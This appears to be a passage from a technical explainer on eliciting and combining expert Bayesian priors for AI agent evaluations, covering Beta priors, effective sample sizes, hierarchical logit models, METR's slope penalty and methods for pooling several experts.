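A computer can fit the Beta distribution to the range directly. The judgement "90% sure that it lies between 15% and 48%" leaves 5% of the probability below 15% and 5% above 48%. This gives two conditions on the distribution's two parameters, and a numerical search finds that Beta(6,14) meets them almost exactly. According to Falconer and colleagues, the software tools SHELF and MATCH fit distributions this way and immediately show the expert the resulting curve. An expert who dislikes the curve can then change their answer.

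*Re-examining informative prior elicitation* mentions that Winkler and colleagues applied this approach in 2002 to the zero-numerator problem, in which the event of interest never occurs in the sample. The same problem arises when an agent solves none of 20 tasks. The observed rate is zero, which few people would accept as the agent's long-run rate, whereas the expert's Beta(6,14) prior gives a posterior mean of 15%.

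The count depends heavily on the range's confidence level. If the expert is 80% sure of 15% to 48%, the fit gives about 12 equivalent observations instead of 20, and if the expert is 95% sure, it gives about 28. If the expert gives quartiles, rounding can matter as much. The quartiles of Beta(6,14) are roughly 23% and 37%. Rounding them inwards to 25% and 35% raises the count to about 37, and rounding them outwards to 20% and 40% cuts it to about 9. *Elicitation of a beta prior for bayesian inference in clinical trials* makes the general criticism that medical investigators can seldom specify such quantities precisely, and that people who elicit priors often ignore this.

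Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, ask the expert for the most likely value, or mode, and a range that holds with "virtual certainty", which they set at 99%. Their algorithm starts from the flat prior and narrows it around the mode until the range contains 99% of the probability. For a range of 25% to 75% with a mode of 50%, the result is Beta(12,12). The result depends heavily on the choice of 99%. If the expert were only 90% sure of that range, the prior should be Beta(5,5), which is worth fewer than half as many observations. O'Hagan's airport example, in which people gave much the same answer for "95% sure" and "almost sure", suggests that this kind of error is common.

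### Whether the counts come out too high

Most of the relevant experiments studied ranges or changes of opinion, so they provide only indirect evidence about counts that experts state themselves. *Subjective Sampling Distributions and Conservatism* (1968) starts from the finding that people revise probabilities after seeing data by less than Bayes' rule requires. Earlier research had attributed this to a poor grasp of what the data implied, which the experiment tried to correct with training. If experts respond to imagined results in the same way, the counts calculated from their revisions will be too high. For example, an expert whose knowledge is worth 20 tasks should move from 30% to 40% after hearing of 6 successes in 10. If the expert moves only to 36%, the calculated count is 40 instead of 20.

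The ranges people give seem to be too narrow. In *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Brown (1973) scored people's distributions once the true answers were known and found, as others had before, that the truth tended to fall in the tails.

It is less clear whether people also overstate the count when an analyst asks for it outright. People who are proud of their expertise might, but someone who has never thought about the matter could just as easily give a low number, such as five. Researchers could test this by experiment. *Supplementary material 2*, a document on experimental design in the journals library of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, describes studies that give participants a known set of observations and no other source of knowledge. The researchers can then calculate the correct posterior and compare it with the elicited one. In such a study,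 a participant who has seen 20 results should say that their knowledge is worth 20 observations.

Until someone runs that experiment, the direct question is best used as a cross-check. If an expert's range implies 20 observations but the expert says their knowledge is worth 100, the analyst can catch the misunderstanding before doing the calculation.

### Two conventions for the same prior

Statisticians use different conventions to measure the strength of a prior. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024), a study of language models as sources of priors, uses a + b as the effective sample size of a Beta(a, b) distribution and calls this a heuristic. Evans and colleagues describe the concentration of a prior by a + b − 2. For a Beta(12, 12) prior, the first convention gives 24 and the second gives 22.

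The conventions differ in which prior represents no information. Under a + b − 2, the flat prior Beta(1,1) counts as zero observations, and every success or failure adds one. Under a + b, the flat prior counts as two observations, and zero corresponds to Beta(0,0), a limiting case that is not a proper distribution.

The a + b convention suits the posterior mean, and the a + b − 2 convention suits the posterior mode. The mode is a weighted average of the prior mode and the observed rate, in which the prior counts as a + b − 2 observations. Huang combined a flat prior with 8 heads in 10 flips and got a posterior mode of 80%, the same as the observed rate, because a + b − 2 is zero for a flat prior. The mean of that same posterior, Beta(9,3), is 75%, because the flat prior's two pseudo-flips pull it towards 50%.

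A further argument for a + b is that, if the expert's uncertainty is accurate, the prior mean has the same expected squared error, as an estimate of the true success rate, as the observed rate in a + b independent tasks. Somebody who trusts a Beta(6,14) prior should therefore be indifferent between the expert's 30% and the raw score from 20 tasks. The count a + b − 2 can also be negative. For Beta(0.5,0.5), a common default prior, it is −1.

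For the expert in the running example, the choice of convention hardly matters once a and b are settled, but it can matter when an analyst converts a stated count back into a prior. If the expert says "20 tasks, of which 6 solved", one analyst will write Beta(6,14), and another will add those results to a flat prior and write Beta(7,15). After 13 successes in 20, their posterior means are 47.5% and 47.6%. But if the expert says "two tasks, neither solved", the first analyst gets Beta(0,2), which is unusable, and the second gets Beta(1,3). Anyone who publishes a count should also publish a and b.

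### Tasks that resemble each other

All of these conversions assume that tasks are independent. Suppose instead that the 20 tasks come in four families of five, such as five repairs to each of four programs, and that results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. An agent with a 30% success rate then has a 65% chance of solving a task if it has solved another from the same family, and a 15% chance if it has failed one. Later tasks in each family add less information because their results are partly predictable from the earlier ones.

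For families of k tasks with correlation ρ, the effective number of independent tasks is

n/(1 + (k−1)ρ)

The effective number of tasks here is 20/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 6.7. The 13 successes in 20 tasks therefore carry about as much information as 4.3 successes in 6.7 independent tasks. Adding these reduced counts to a Beta(6,14) prior gives a posterior mean of 38.8%, compared with 47.5% if we treat all 20 tasks as independent.

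This works only if the prior is also measured in independent tasks. A standard deviation or a range describes the success rate, so the Beta formula converts it into a number of independent tasks. When an expert states a count directly, however, the unit is whatever the expert had in mind. If the expert was thinking of 20 tasks in similar families, those tasks are also worth only 6.7 independent ones, and the posterior mean goes back to 47.5%.

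Imagined results can mix the units without anyone noticing. Suppose the expert's knowledge is worth 20 independent tasks, and the analyst asks about 6 successes in 10 tasks from two families. The expert correctly treats these as only 3.3 independent tasks and moves from 30% to 34.3%. The analyst, who puts n = 10 into the formula, gets a count of 60. That number is correct as long as the analyst also counts the real evaluation in family tasks:

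| Unit for the prior | Unit for the results | Prior count | Results count | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks | Independent tasks | 20 | 6.7 | 38.8% |
| Family tasks | Family tasks | 60 | 20 | 38.8% |
| Independent tasks | Family tasks | 20 | 20 | 47.5% |
| Family tasks | Independent tasks | 60 | 6.7 | 33.5% |

The last two rows are mistakes. The simplest way to avoid them is to give the imagined sample the same structure as the real one and tell the expert what that structure is.

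Four families are too few to estimate the correlation with any precision, so an analyst would have to estimate it from earlier models' results on similar tasks, or try several values. With a correlation of 0.2, the 20 tasks are worth about 11 independent ones, and with 0.8 they are worth about 5. Five repeated attempts at each of four tasks also form four families, probably with a high correlation.

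### Discounts and caps

Even a carefully derived count measures only how concentrated the prior is. Selby and colleagues also use a measure that depends on accuracy: how many real observations a simple statistical model needs before it predicts as well as the prior does. By a similar standard, if the agent's true rate were 65%, the raw score from just two tasks would typically be closer to the truth than the expert's 30%, even though the prior was counted as 20 observations.

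Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so an analyst may reduce the count before using it, and can base the reduction on past calibration. In the worst studies that O'Hagan reviews, people's 95% intervals contained the true value only 65% of the time. If the expert in the example is equally overconfident, the standard deviation should be about 2.1 times as large, which lowers the count from 20 to about 4. The milder overconfidence that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found for four-step questions lowers it only to about 12. After 13 successes in 20 tasks, the posterior mean is about 59% with the larger reduction and 52% with the smaller one.

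Those experts were not predicting the performance of AI models, so an expert's own record would be a better guide where one exists. If the expert's past predictions of success rates had a root-mean-square error of 15 percentage points, the analyst can put 0.15 into the formula in place of the stated standard deviation, which gives a count of about 8. Falconer and colleagues describe a more elaborate technique that models an expert's biases from past estimates and corrects the new ones, but they point out that it is impossible without such a record.

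An analyst may also discount a prior because the expert's knowledge is only partly relevant, for instance if it comes mostly from an older model. Multiplying both parameters by the same fraction keeps the mean and lowers the number of equivalent observations. Halving the parameters of Beta(6,14) gives Beta(3,7), and the posterior mean becomes 53.3%. Power priors, which Mikkola and colleagues list among the methods for borrowing from historical data, similarly multiply the old successes and failures by a fraction between 0 and 1.

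The analyst can instead cap the number of equivalent observations. A cap of half the number of tasks in the evaluation limits the prior's weight to one third, however sure the expert is. In the example, this cap reduces the count to 10, which also gives Beta(3,7). But it makes the prior depend on the size of the evaluation. With the same knowledge, the same expert could contribute up to 50 equivalent observations to an evaluation of 100 tasks. A fixed limit, such as 10 observations for any single expert, avoids this, but the number is still a policy choice and the analyst should present it as one.

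Discounts and caps don't change the prior's mean, so they limit the harm from a bad estimate without correcting it. They also discard information when the expert was right to be confident. The analyst has to fix the rule before the run and file it with the expert's answers, because someone who chose the discount after seeing 13 successes could report any posterior mean from 47.5% to almost 65%.

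## What replaces the count when the statistical model has many parameters?

A count of equivalent observations describes a belief about one success rate, but many evaluations estimate several, such as one each for coding, reasoning and cybersecurity. A hierarchical model is a compromise between giving each domain its own Beta prior, which means the reasoning results tell the analyst nothing about coding, and pooling all the results, which ignores real differences between domains. Each domain keeps its own success rate, but the model treats these rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's centre and spread from the data. Estimates for domains with few results then move towards the common centre.

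Hierarchical models can make small evaluations more stable. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compared hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of results. But the centre and the spread are now parameters too, and each needs a prior.

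### The logit scale

Analysts usually fit these models to the logit of the success rate, log(θ/(1−θ)). Success rates of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% have logits of about 0, 1, 2 and 3, and rates below 50% have negative logits. Any number on this scale converts back to a rate between 0 and 100%, so analysts can use Normal distributions without giving probability to impossible rates. They can also add effects together on this scale, and the same effect changes a rate less when the rate is close to 0 or 100%. If harder tasks lower the logit by 1, an agent that solved 50% of the easier tasks will solve 27% of the harder ones, while an agent that solved 95% will still solve 88%.

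Experts don't have direct beliefs about the standard deviation of domain effects in logits. They have trouble with most questions about parameters, and Bockting (2026) notes in *Simulation-based expert prior elicitation* that a transformation such as the logit can make this worse. The analyst therefore has to translate between parameters and quantities experts can judge, both to find out what a default prior implies and to turn an expert's answers into a new prior.

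### What the priors in HiBayES imply

The first worked example from Luettgau and colleagues estimates how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet does in two domains, from 1,257 coding responses and 6,768 reasoning responses. With θ_j for the success rate in domain j, the model is:

- Correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(n_j, θ_j)
- logit(θ_j) ~ Normal(M, σ_domain)
- M = μ + σ_overall × z
- μ ~ Normal(0, 1) and z ~ Normal(0, 1)
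- σ_overall ~ HalfNormal(0.5)
- σ_domain ~ HalfNormal(0.1)

M is the common centre and σ_domain is the spread between domains. A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, which suits a spread because it cannot be negative.

Normal(0,1) has 95% of its probability between −1.96 and 1.96, or between success rates of 12% and 88%. To convert it into equivalent observations, we can compare its information with that of a single test result. On the logit scale one result carries information θ(1−θ), and a Normal prior with standard deviation s carries 1/s², so the prior is worth about

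1/(s² × θ(1−θ))

observations. At 50% that is 1/0.25, or 4. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance gives 4.8. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, and four or five observations fits that description. The term σ_overall × z weakens the prior a little further, widening the range for M to roughly 10% to 90%.

The prior for σ_domain is much stronger. Its median is 0.067, and it implies a 95% chance that two domains with success rates near 50% differ by at most about 8 percentage points. Claude's estimated rates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Under the prior, a gap that large in logits had a probability of less than one in a million.

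With thousands of responses, the data outweighed the prior and the estimates came out close to the raw scores. In a small evaluation, the prior would dominate. Suppose an agent solves 9 of 20 coding tasks (45%) and 17 of 20 reasoning tasks (85%). With the same priors, the estimated gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 2. If σ_domain is 0.1 and the centre is known, the prior for each domain carries as much weight as 1/(0.01 × 0.25), or 400, observations, so 20 tasks have little effect on the estimate. Anyone who uses these defaults in a small evaluation is assuming that domains barely differ.

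The model for agents in the same paper uses HalfNormal(0.1) for the spread between easy, medium and hard tasks. This prior implies hardly any difference between the levels and doesn't encode which is easiest, although the researchers argue that evaluators know models do better on easy tasks. The dataset was again large, with 11,650 observations.

Vague priors can also combine into an informative one. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchical model that sorts similar prompts into clusters and gives each cluster's success rate a flat prior. For 20 prompts, the prior on the number of clusters has a mean of about 11. The average of 11 independent rates with flat priors has a 95% chance of lying between 33% and 67%, so the prior for overall performance is far from flat.

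The effect is visible in their results on a test of whether models invent software packages, where the raw success rate of the attacks was 4%. A comparison model that treated every prompt as its own cluster estimated 7%, because each flat prior added one success and one failure to a prompt's 25 attempts. Their proposed method, which uses fewer clusters, estimated about 5%. To catch such effects, Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the complete prior before seeing any data.

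### Moving the expert's prior to the logit scale

The Beta(6,14) prior from the running example converts exactly. If θ has a Beta(a,b) distribution, its logit has

mean = ψ(a) − ψ(b)

variance = ψ′(a) + ψ′(b)

where ψ is the digamma function, available in any statistics package, and ψ′ is its derivative. For Beta(6,14) the mean is −0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.51. The mean converts back to 29%, slightly below the expert's 30%, because the logit stretches low rates more than middling ones.

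A Normal(−0.90, 0.51) distribution is a close substitute. Its central 95% runs from 13% to 52%, compared with 13% to 51% for the Beta. After 13 successes in 20 tasks, the Normal gives a posterior mean of about 48.6% and the Beta gives 47.5%, because the Normal puts slightly more probability on high rates.

To use this prior in the HiBayES model, the analyst would replace Normal(0,1) with Normal(−0.90, 0.51) and remove the σ_overall × z term, which would otherwise add uncertainty that the expert did not express. This is right only if the expert was thinking of average performance across domains. A belief about one domain also includes uncertainty about how far that domain is from the average.

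### Asking how far apart two domains could be

An expert can describe the spread between domains in terms of scores. The analyst might ask, "Imagine we tested the agent on thousands of tasks in each of many domains, then compared its scores for pairs of domains. How big would the typical gap be, with half the pairs closer together and half further apart?"

Suppose the expert says that a typical pair would score 25% and 35%. The logits are −1.10 and −0.62, a gap of 0.48. If domain logits follow a Normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the median gap between two of them is 0.95σ. The expert's σ is therefore 0.48/0.95, or 0.50. The analyst should ask the expert for both scores rather than only their difference, because a difference of ten percentage points is larger in logits near 5% than near 50%.

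This answer gives a best guess for σ but no uncertainty around it. A half-normal distribution with a median of 0.50 has a scale of 0.50/0.674, or about 0.75. It leaves a 5% chance that σ exceeds 1.46, which would make a typical pair of scores about 18% and 46%. The analyst can read those scores back to the expert and choose a narrower distribution if they seem absurd. The scale of 0.75 is more than seven times the 0.1 in HiBayES. In the example with 9 and 17 successes, fixing σ at the expert's 0.50 leaves a gap of about 21 percentage points instead of 2.

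Questions about results can also help set priors for less intuitive parameters. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, Luettgau and colleagues found that models usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. Their statistical model for agents therefore draws each task's success rate from a Beta distribution with a concentration φ, the sum of its two parameters. Here φ measures how much tasks differ, not how much anybody knows. The prior on φ has a mean of 10.

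If an agent solves 30% of attempts on average and makes ten attempts at each task, it will get the same result all ten times on about 9% of tasks when φ is 10, and on about 45% when φ is 1. Someone who has watched agents repeat tasks could say which figure is more realistic without knowing what φ means.

### Effective sample size for any prior

A Beta(a, b) prior is equivalent to a + b observations. For other priors, statisticians have proposed several general definitions of prior effective sample size. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* explains that these definitions start from a very vague prior and count how many imaginary observations must be added to match the prior in question. The definitions differ in which property of the distribution they match, such as its variance or curvature.

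Morita, Thall and Müller proposed a widely used version in 2008. As *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* explains, they widen the original prior until it is almost uninformative, then find the sample size that restores the original amount of information. They measure that information at a single point. For a prior on the log-odds, the clinical-trials paper instead divides the prior's precision (1/s²) by the information that one observation provides on average under the prior.

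Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) argue in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* that, under any sensible measure, if a prior is worth 20 observations and the analyst collects N more, the posterior should be worth 20 + N on average. They show that the earlier methods fail this test for some priors. Their replacement, the expected local-information-ratio, divides the prior's information by the information in one observation at every possible parameter value, then averages the ratio over the prior. For Beta(6,14) on the logit scale, the prior's information is 20 × θ(1−θ) and that of one result is θ(1−θ), so the ratio is 20 everywhere, which equals a + b.

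The table below gives four measures for each of three Normal priors on the logit scale. The third prior has a median success rate of 5% and a 95% range from 0.7% to 26%, so it might describe a very hard evaluation.

| Measure | Expert's prior, Normal(−0.90, 0.51) | Default, Normal(0, 1) | Hard evaluation, Normal(−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information at the prior's centre (Morita, Thall and Müller) | 19 | 4.0 | 22 |
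| Precision divided by average information per result | 20 | 4.8 | 17 |
| Expected local-information-ratio | 21 | 5.3 | 35 |
| Beta distribution with the same mean and variance | 19 | 4.8 | 13 |

The choice of measure makes little difference for the expert's prior, but for the hard evaluation the counts range from 13 to 35. When success is very rare, one more result adds little information about the logit, so the prior's information is large by comparison. The local-information-ratio gives a lot of weight to those low rates, while matching the mean and variance gives more weight to the prior's long upper tail. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) reports that the moment-matching method tends to give very low counts, and that the single-point method can give high ones when the prior is a mixture of several distributions. Anyone publishing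 a count should therefore name the measure and preferably give the prior as well.

A single count may not exist when a model has several parameters. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) adds up separate counts for different periods of a trial. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* calls the multivariate calculation "not trivial" and works out how much the prior contributes to one chosen quantity at a time. The second approach suits a hierarchical evaluation better. In the HiBayES example, the prior is worth about 3 observations for the overall centre, but hundreds for a single domain once the centre is known. Adding these counts would not measure the prior's contribution to either quantity.

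### Matching simulated results to the expert's answers

The conversions so far work because each answer determines one parameter. In larger models a predicted score may depend on a dozen. Bockting's method searches for priors that would produce the expert's answers:

1. The analyst writes down the statistical model and the type of prior for each parameter, leaving the priors' means and spreads open.
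2. The expert answers questions about results or parameters, for example with quartiles for the score in each domain.
3. A computer picks starting values, draws parameters from the resulting priors, simulates evaluation results and calculates the same quartiles from them.
4. It measures how far the simulated quartiles are from the expert's.
5. It adjusts the priors' means and spreads to reduce the difference, and repeats from step 3 until the difference stops shrinking.

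Bockting and Bürkner have released the method as a Python package, *elicito* (2025). The first version recovered the correct priors in all four of its tests, which included a binomial regression and a hierarchical model and used 700 to 1,000 rounds of adjustment each. The experts in these tests were simulated. The researchers chose a prior, calculated the answers that a perfectly consistent expert would give, and checked whether the method could find the prior again. As Bockting acknowledges, they also supplied many answers, some about quantities that are hard to interpret. The tests show that the search works, but not whether it helps real people, who give few answers and contradict themselves.

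The search is also slow for a live session with an expert, since the original tests took 30 to 90 minutes each. *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (2024), by Bockting, Radev and Bürkner, uses neural networks to represent priors of almost any shape, including priors with correlated parameters. This method took about 7 to 15 minutes on graphics processors, after considerable tuning.

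A deeper difficulty is that several priors can fit the same answers. Suppose the expert describes the agent's success rate in one domain, and the answer corresponds to a logit with mean −0.90 and standard deviation 0.51. The variance, about 0.255, is the sum of uncertainty about the centre and variation between domains. A standard deviation of 0.50 for the centre and 0.07 between domains fits the answer, and so does 0.10 for the centre and 0.50 between domains. Suppose a very large test then shows that the agent's true rate in that domain is 50%. The estimate for a second domain rises from 29% to about 50% under the first prior but hardly changes under the second.

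Here the analyst has to ask about the gap between domains, or about how a result in one would change the expert's estimate for another, since more questions about the first domain would not help. Bockting recommends running the search repeatedly from different starting points to see how much the resulting priors vary, and the 2024 paper uses 30 runs for each test. If some of these priors look unrealistic to the expert, the questions did not capture something the expert knows. If the answers carry almost no information, the method returns its random starting values.

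An analyst can also choose between equally good fits by adding a penalty to the search. Bockting cites work by Manderson and Goudie that uses a penalty to favour wider priors. Under standard conditions, adding such a penalty is equivalent to placing another prior on the quantities being fitted.

### METR's slope penalty

Penalties of this kind can enter an evaluation without anyone thinking of them as priors. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, summarises each model's performance with a curve that has two parameters. The curve relates the chance of success to the time t that a task takes a human:

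probability of success = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software chose the h and β that maximised 10 times the log-likelihood (a measure of fit) minus a penalty of β², as METR explained in a post that month. In Bayesian terms, it found the most probable values under a bell-shaped prior for the slope β, centred on zero, and a prior for h that made all values equally likely. A slope of zero would mean that a model solves day-long tasks as often as one-minute tasks. Nobody at METR had claimed to believe that, and METR treats the penalty as a mistake in its post.

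The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which distorted h even though h itself had no penalty. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results mainly determine the left part of the curve, and the horizon has to be extrapolated from there. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, a slope of 0.65 puts the 50% point at 8.4 hours, while a slope of 0.60 puts it at 10.1 hours. For weak models, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and a curve that is too shallow puts the 50% point too low.

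METR fixed the problem by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The correction was small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. But METR could not have detected the error from those intervals, because resampling the tasks leaves the penalty in place.

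The post also tested a better-motivated version of the same idea, which pulls each model's slope towards the average slope. Predictions for task families left out of the fit kept improving as the pull grew stronger, and were best when all models shared a single slope. With a shared slope, the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest, is a little over 8 hours instead of 12. This reasonable change of assumption changed the estimate more than the mistake had.

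An expert could supply a prior for the slope by answering a question about scores: "If an agent solves half of all one-hour tasks, what share of four-hour tasks will it solve?" An answer of 30% implies a slope of 0.61. METR's corrected horizons for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, imply a slope of 0.59.

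## How are the judgements of several experts combined?

A prior based on one expert's judgement is only as reliable as that judgement. Evaluators can question several experts instead, but must then combine their answers into one prior. They can average the answers, give more weight to experts with better track records, or ask the group to discuss the question and reach a joint view.

Suppose a second expert has studied the same 20-task evaluation and expects the agent to solve about 70% of such tasks. This expert's beliefs match a Beta(14,6) prior, while the first expert's match Beta(6,14). Each prior carries as much weight as 20 observations.

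### Averaging densities or quantiles

To average the densities, the analyst takes the mean height of the two curves at every possible success rate. Statisticians call the result a linear opinion pool. Here its mean is 50%, and its variance has two parts. Each expert's own uncertainty contributes 0.01, and the distance of 0.2 between each expert's mean and the joint mean contributes 0.2², or 0.04. The total is 0.05, which the conversion formula turns into

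κ = (0.5 × 0.5)/0.05 − 1 = 4

Two experts whose priors are each equivalent to 20 observations therefore combine into a prior equivalent to four. The count falls because their estimates, 30% and 70%, are so far apart that the panel as a whole doesn't know much about the agent.

To average the quantiles, the analyst takes the mean of the experts' 5th percentiles, then of their medians, and so on. The joint mean is again 50%, but the prior is now equivalent to about 24 observations. Its central 95% runs from 31% to 69%, but each expert gave that range only about a 45% chance. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1, another's is 10 to 11, and the averaged range is 5 to 6, which overlaps with neither.

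An analyst might also add the two experts' parameters, reasoning that two experts know more than one. The result is Beta(20,20), which gives their combined judgement the weight of 40 observations.

| Rule | Prior mean | Central 95% of the prior | Equivalent observations | Posterior mean after 13 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average densities, equal weights | 50% | 15% to 85% | 4 | 66.0% |
| Average densities, weights 80:20 for the first expert | 38% | 13% to 81% | 5.6 | 62.6% |
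| Average quantiles | 50% | 31% to 69% | 24 | 56.8% |
| Add the counts | 50% | 35% to 65% | 40 | 55.0% |

Because the equally weighted density average keeps the two experts' views as separate humps, it gives a posterior mean of 66%, slightly above the observed 65%. A score of 13 out of 20 is about 12 times as probable under the second expert's prior as under the first's, so Bayes' rule moves nearly all the weight to the second expert. Replacing the two humps with a single Beta(2,2) curve, which has the same mean and variance, gives a posterior mean of 62.5%. That curve's count of four describes the width of the pooled prior but not its shape, so the analyst should keep both components in the calculation.

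Studies disagree about whether it is better to average experts' probability densities or their quantiles. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) shows that the two averages always have the same mean and that the quantile average is always narrower. It also found that the quantile average did better on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. But *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared the two on 49 expert panels that had answered questions with known answers. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the quantile average as inaccurate for 28 of the panels and the density average for two.

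The quality of the individual forecasts may explain the difference. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, a rule based on medians is equivalent to combining quantiles under certain conditions, and it is better calibrated than the density average when the experts are independent and well calibrated. Professional economic forecasters may come close to meeting that standard. Nobody has shown that people who predict AI evaluations do, so the density average is the safer default.

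Averaging only the experts' best guesses is riskier still. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of their pooled distributions were close to the true value of 200. Across 570 predictions, averaged medians typically had errors 1.46 times as large as those of the median of the equally weighted density average. Cooke (2026) adds in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts' errors can be so extreme that the average may not settle on any value as more experts are included. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far one extreme guess can shift the average.

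### Why counts should not be added

Adding the counts would be reasonable if the experts had separate evidence, for instance if each had watched the agent attempt a different 20 tasks. But if both experts were well calibrated and their errors were independent, their estimates would differ by 40 percentage points only about once in 200 cases. The gap suggests that at least one is overconfident, or that they answered different questions.

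Agreement among experts can mislead more than disagreement, because people who follow AI models read the same leaderboards and launch announcements. If a leaderboard overstates a model's ability, perhaps because the model's training data contained similar tasks, everyone who relies on that leaderboard will overestimate the model. Ten experts who all say 30% may be relying on the same piece of evidence.

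A simple model shows how much this matters. Let each expert's error have a variance of 0.01, half of it from sources that all the experts share and half from the expert's own judgement. Averaging the estimates of N experts shrinks only the private half:

variance = 0.005 + 0.005/N

| Experts who all expect 30% | Added counts | Count allowing for shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 27 |
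| 10 | 200 | 37 |
| Any number | No limit | At most 41 |

The density average makes the opposite assumption. Ten identical Beta(6,14) priors average to Beta(6,14), worth 20 observations, as if the other nine had contributed nothing. That may be too cautious. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi mention research on older panels in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors, although those experts weren't predicting AI models. Until someone measures the correlation in this field, an analyst can use the density average and ask each expert to list the sources behind their estimate.

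Hartley proposes a Bayesian model that treats the experts' answers as data. It groups experts who tend to answer alike and corrects for each expert's past biases before combining their answers. In tests on more than twenty studies, the model was more statistically accurate than performance weighting, described next, but produced wider distributions.

### Weighting experts by their record

If some experts are better than others, an equal average gives the better ones too little weight. Seniority is a poor guide to expert accuracy. Hartley cites a 2011 study of about 110 life scientists in which people's ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them. Both ratings correlated with age, experience and qualifications, but neither the ratings nor these attributes correlated with the accuracy of people's answers.

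Roger Cooke's classical model, which he developed in the 1980s, measures performance directly. It relies on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know and the experts don't. It works as follows:

1. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every seed question and for the question of interest.
2. The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each of the four ranges that these values define. For a well-calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
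3. A calibration score measures how compatible the actual shares are with the expected ones.
4. An information score rewards narrow distributions.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst then averages the densities with these weights.

With M seed questions, actual shares s₁ to s₄ and expected shares p₁ to p₄, the calibration score comes from the statistic

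2M × Σ sᵢ log(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds this number. It is a p-value for the hypothesis that the expert is well calibrated.

Ten seed questions give only a rough score. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares two imaginary experts who give the same 90% ranges for ten questions and the same medians for six. On the other four, one expert's medians are exactly right. Because an exact hit counts as falling in the range below the median, this expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83. With ten questions, the method can also fail to detect overconfidence. Suppose four of the ten answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, two below and two above, and the other six are split evenly around the medians. The expert still scores 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

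Even so, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found large differences between experts. They analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions, and about three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level. They then set performance weights using about 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

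That comparison scored each method by calibration multiplied by information, the same product on which the performance weights are based. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43, but performance weights scored higher overall because they gave narrower distributions. A prior built with performance weights is therefore worth more equivalent observations but is somewhat less reliable.

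The researchers also tested whether chance could explain the differences between experts. They randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If performance depended only on chance, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded the scrambled panels' 95th percentile in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They still estimate that chance could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

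Even when experts differ in skill, a particular study may not identify the best one. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers recalculated the weights with every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them went from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

### Discussion

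Discussion can change the experts' answers, whereas averaging and weighting take them as fixed and so can't uncover a misunderstanding behind them. Two experts who estimate 30% and 70% may discover that the first assumed one attempt per task and the second assumed three. If the second expert then moves to Beta(6,14), the pooled prior is equivalent to 20 observations instead of four.

In SHELF, the experts first record their own judgements, then discuss them and agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the debate. In the IDEA protocol, the experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguity, not to reach consensus, and the analyst averages their revised estimates. Both protocols assume that experts change their judgements because of good arguments. Hartley warns that they may also do so because of groupthink or deference to authority, which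 skilled facilitation can reduce but not remove.

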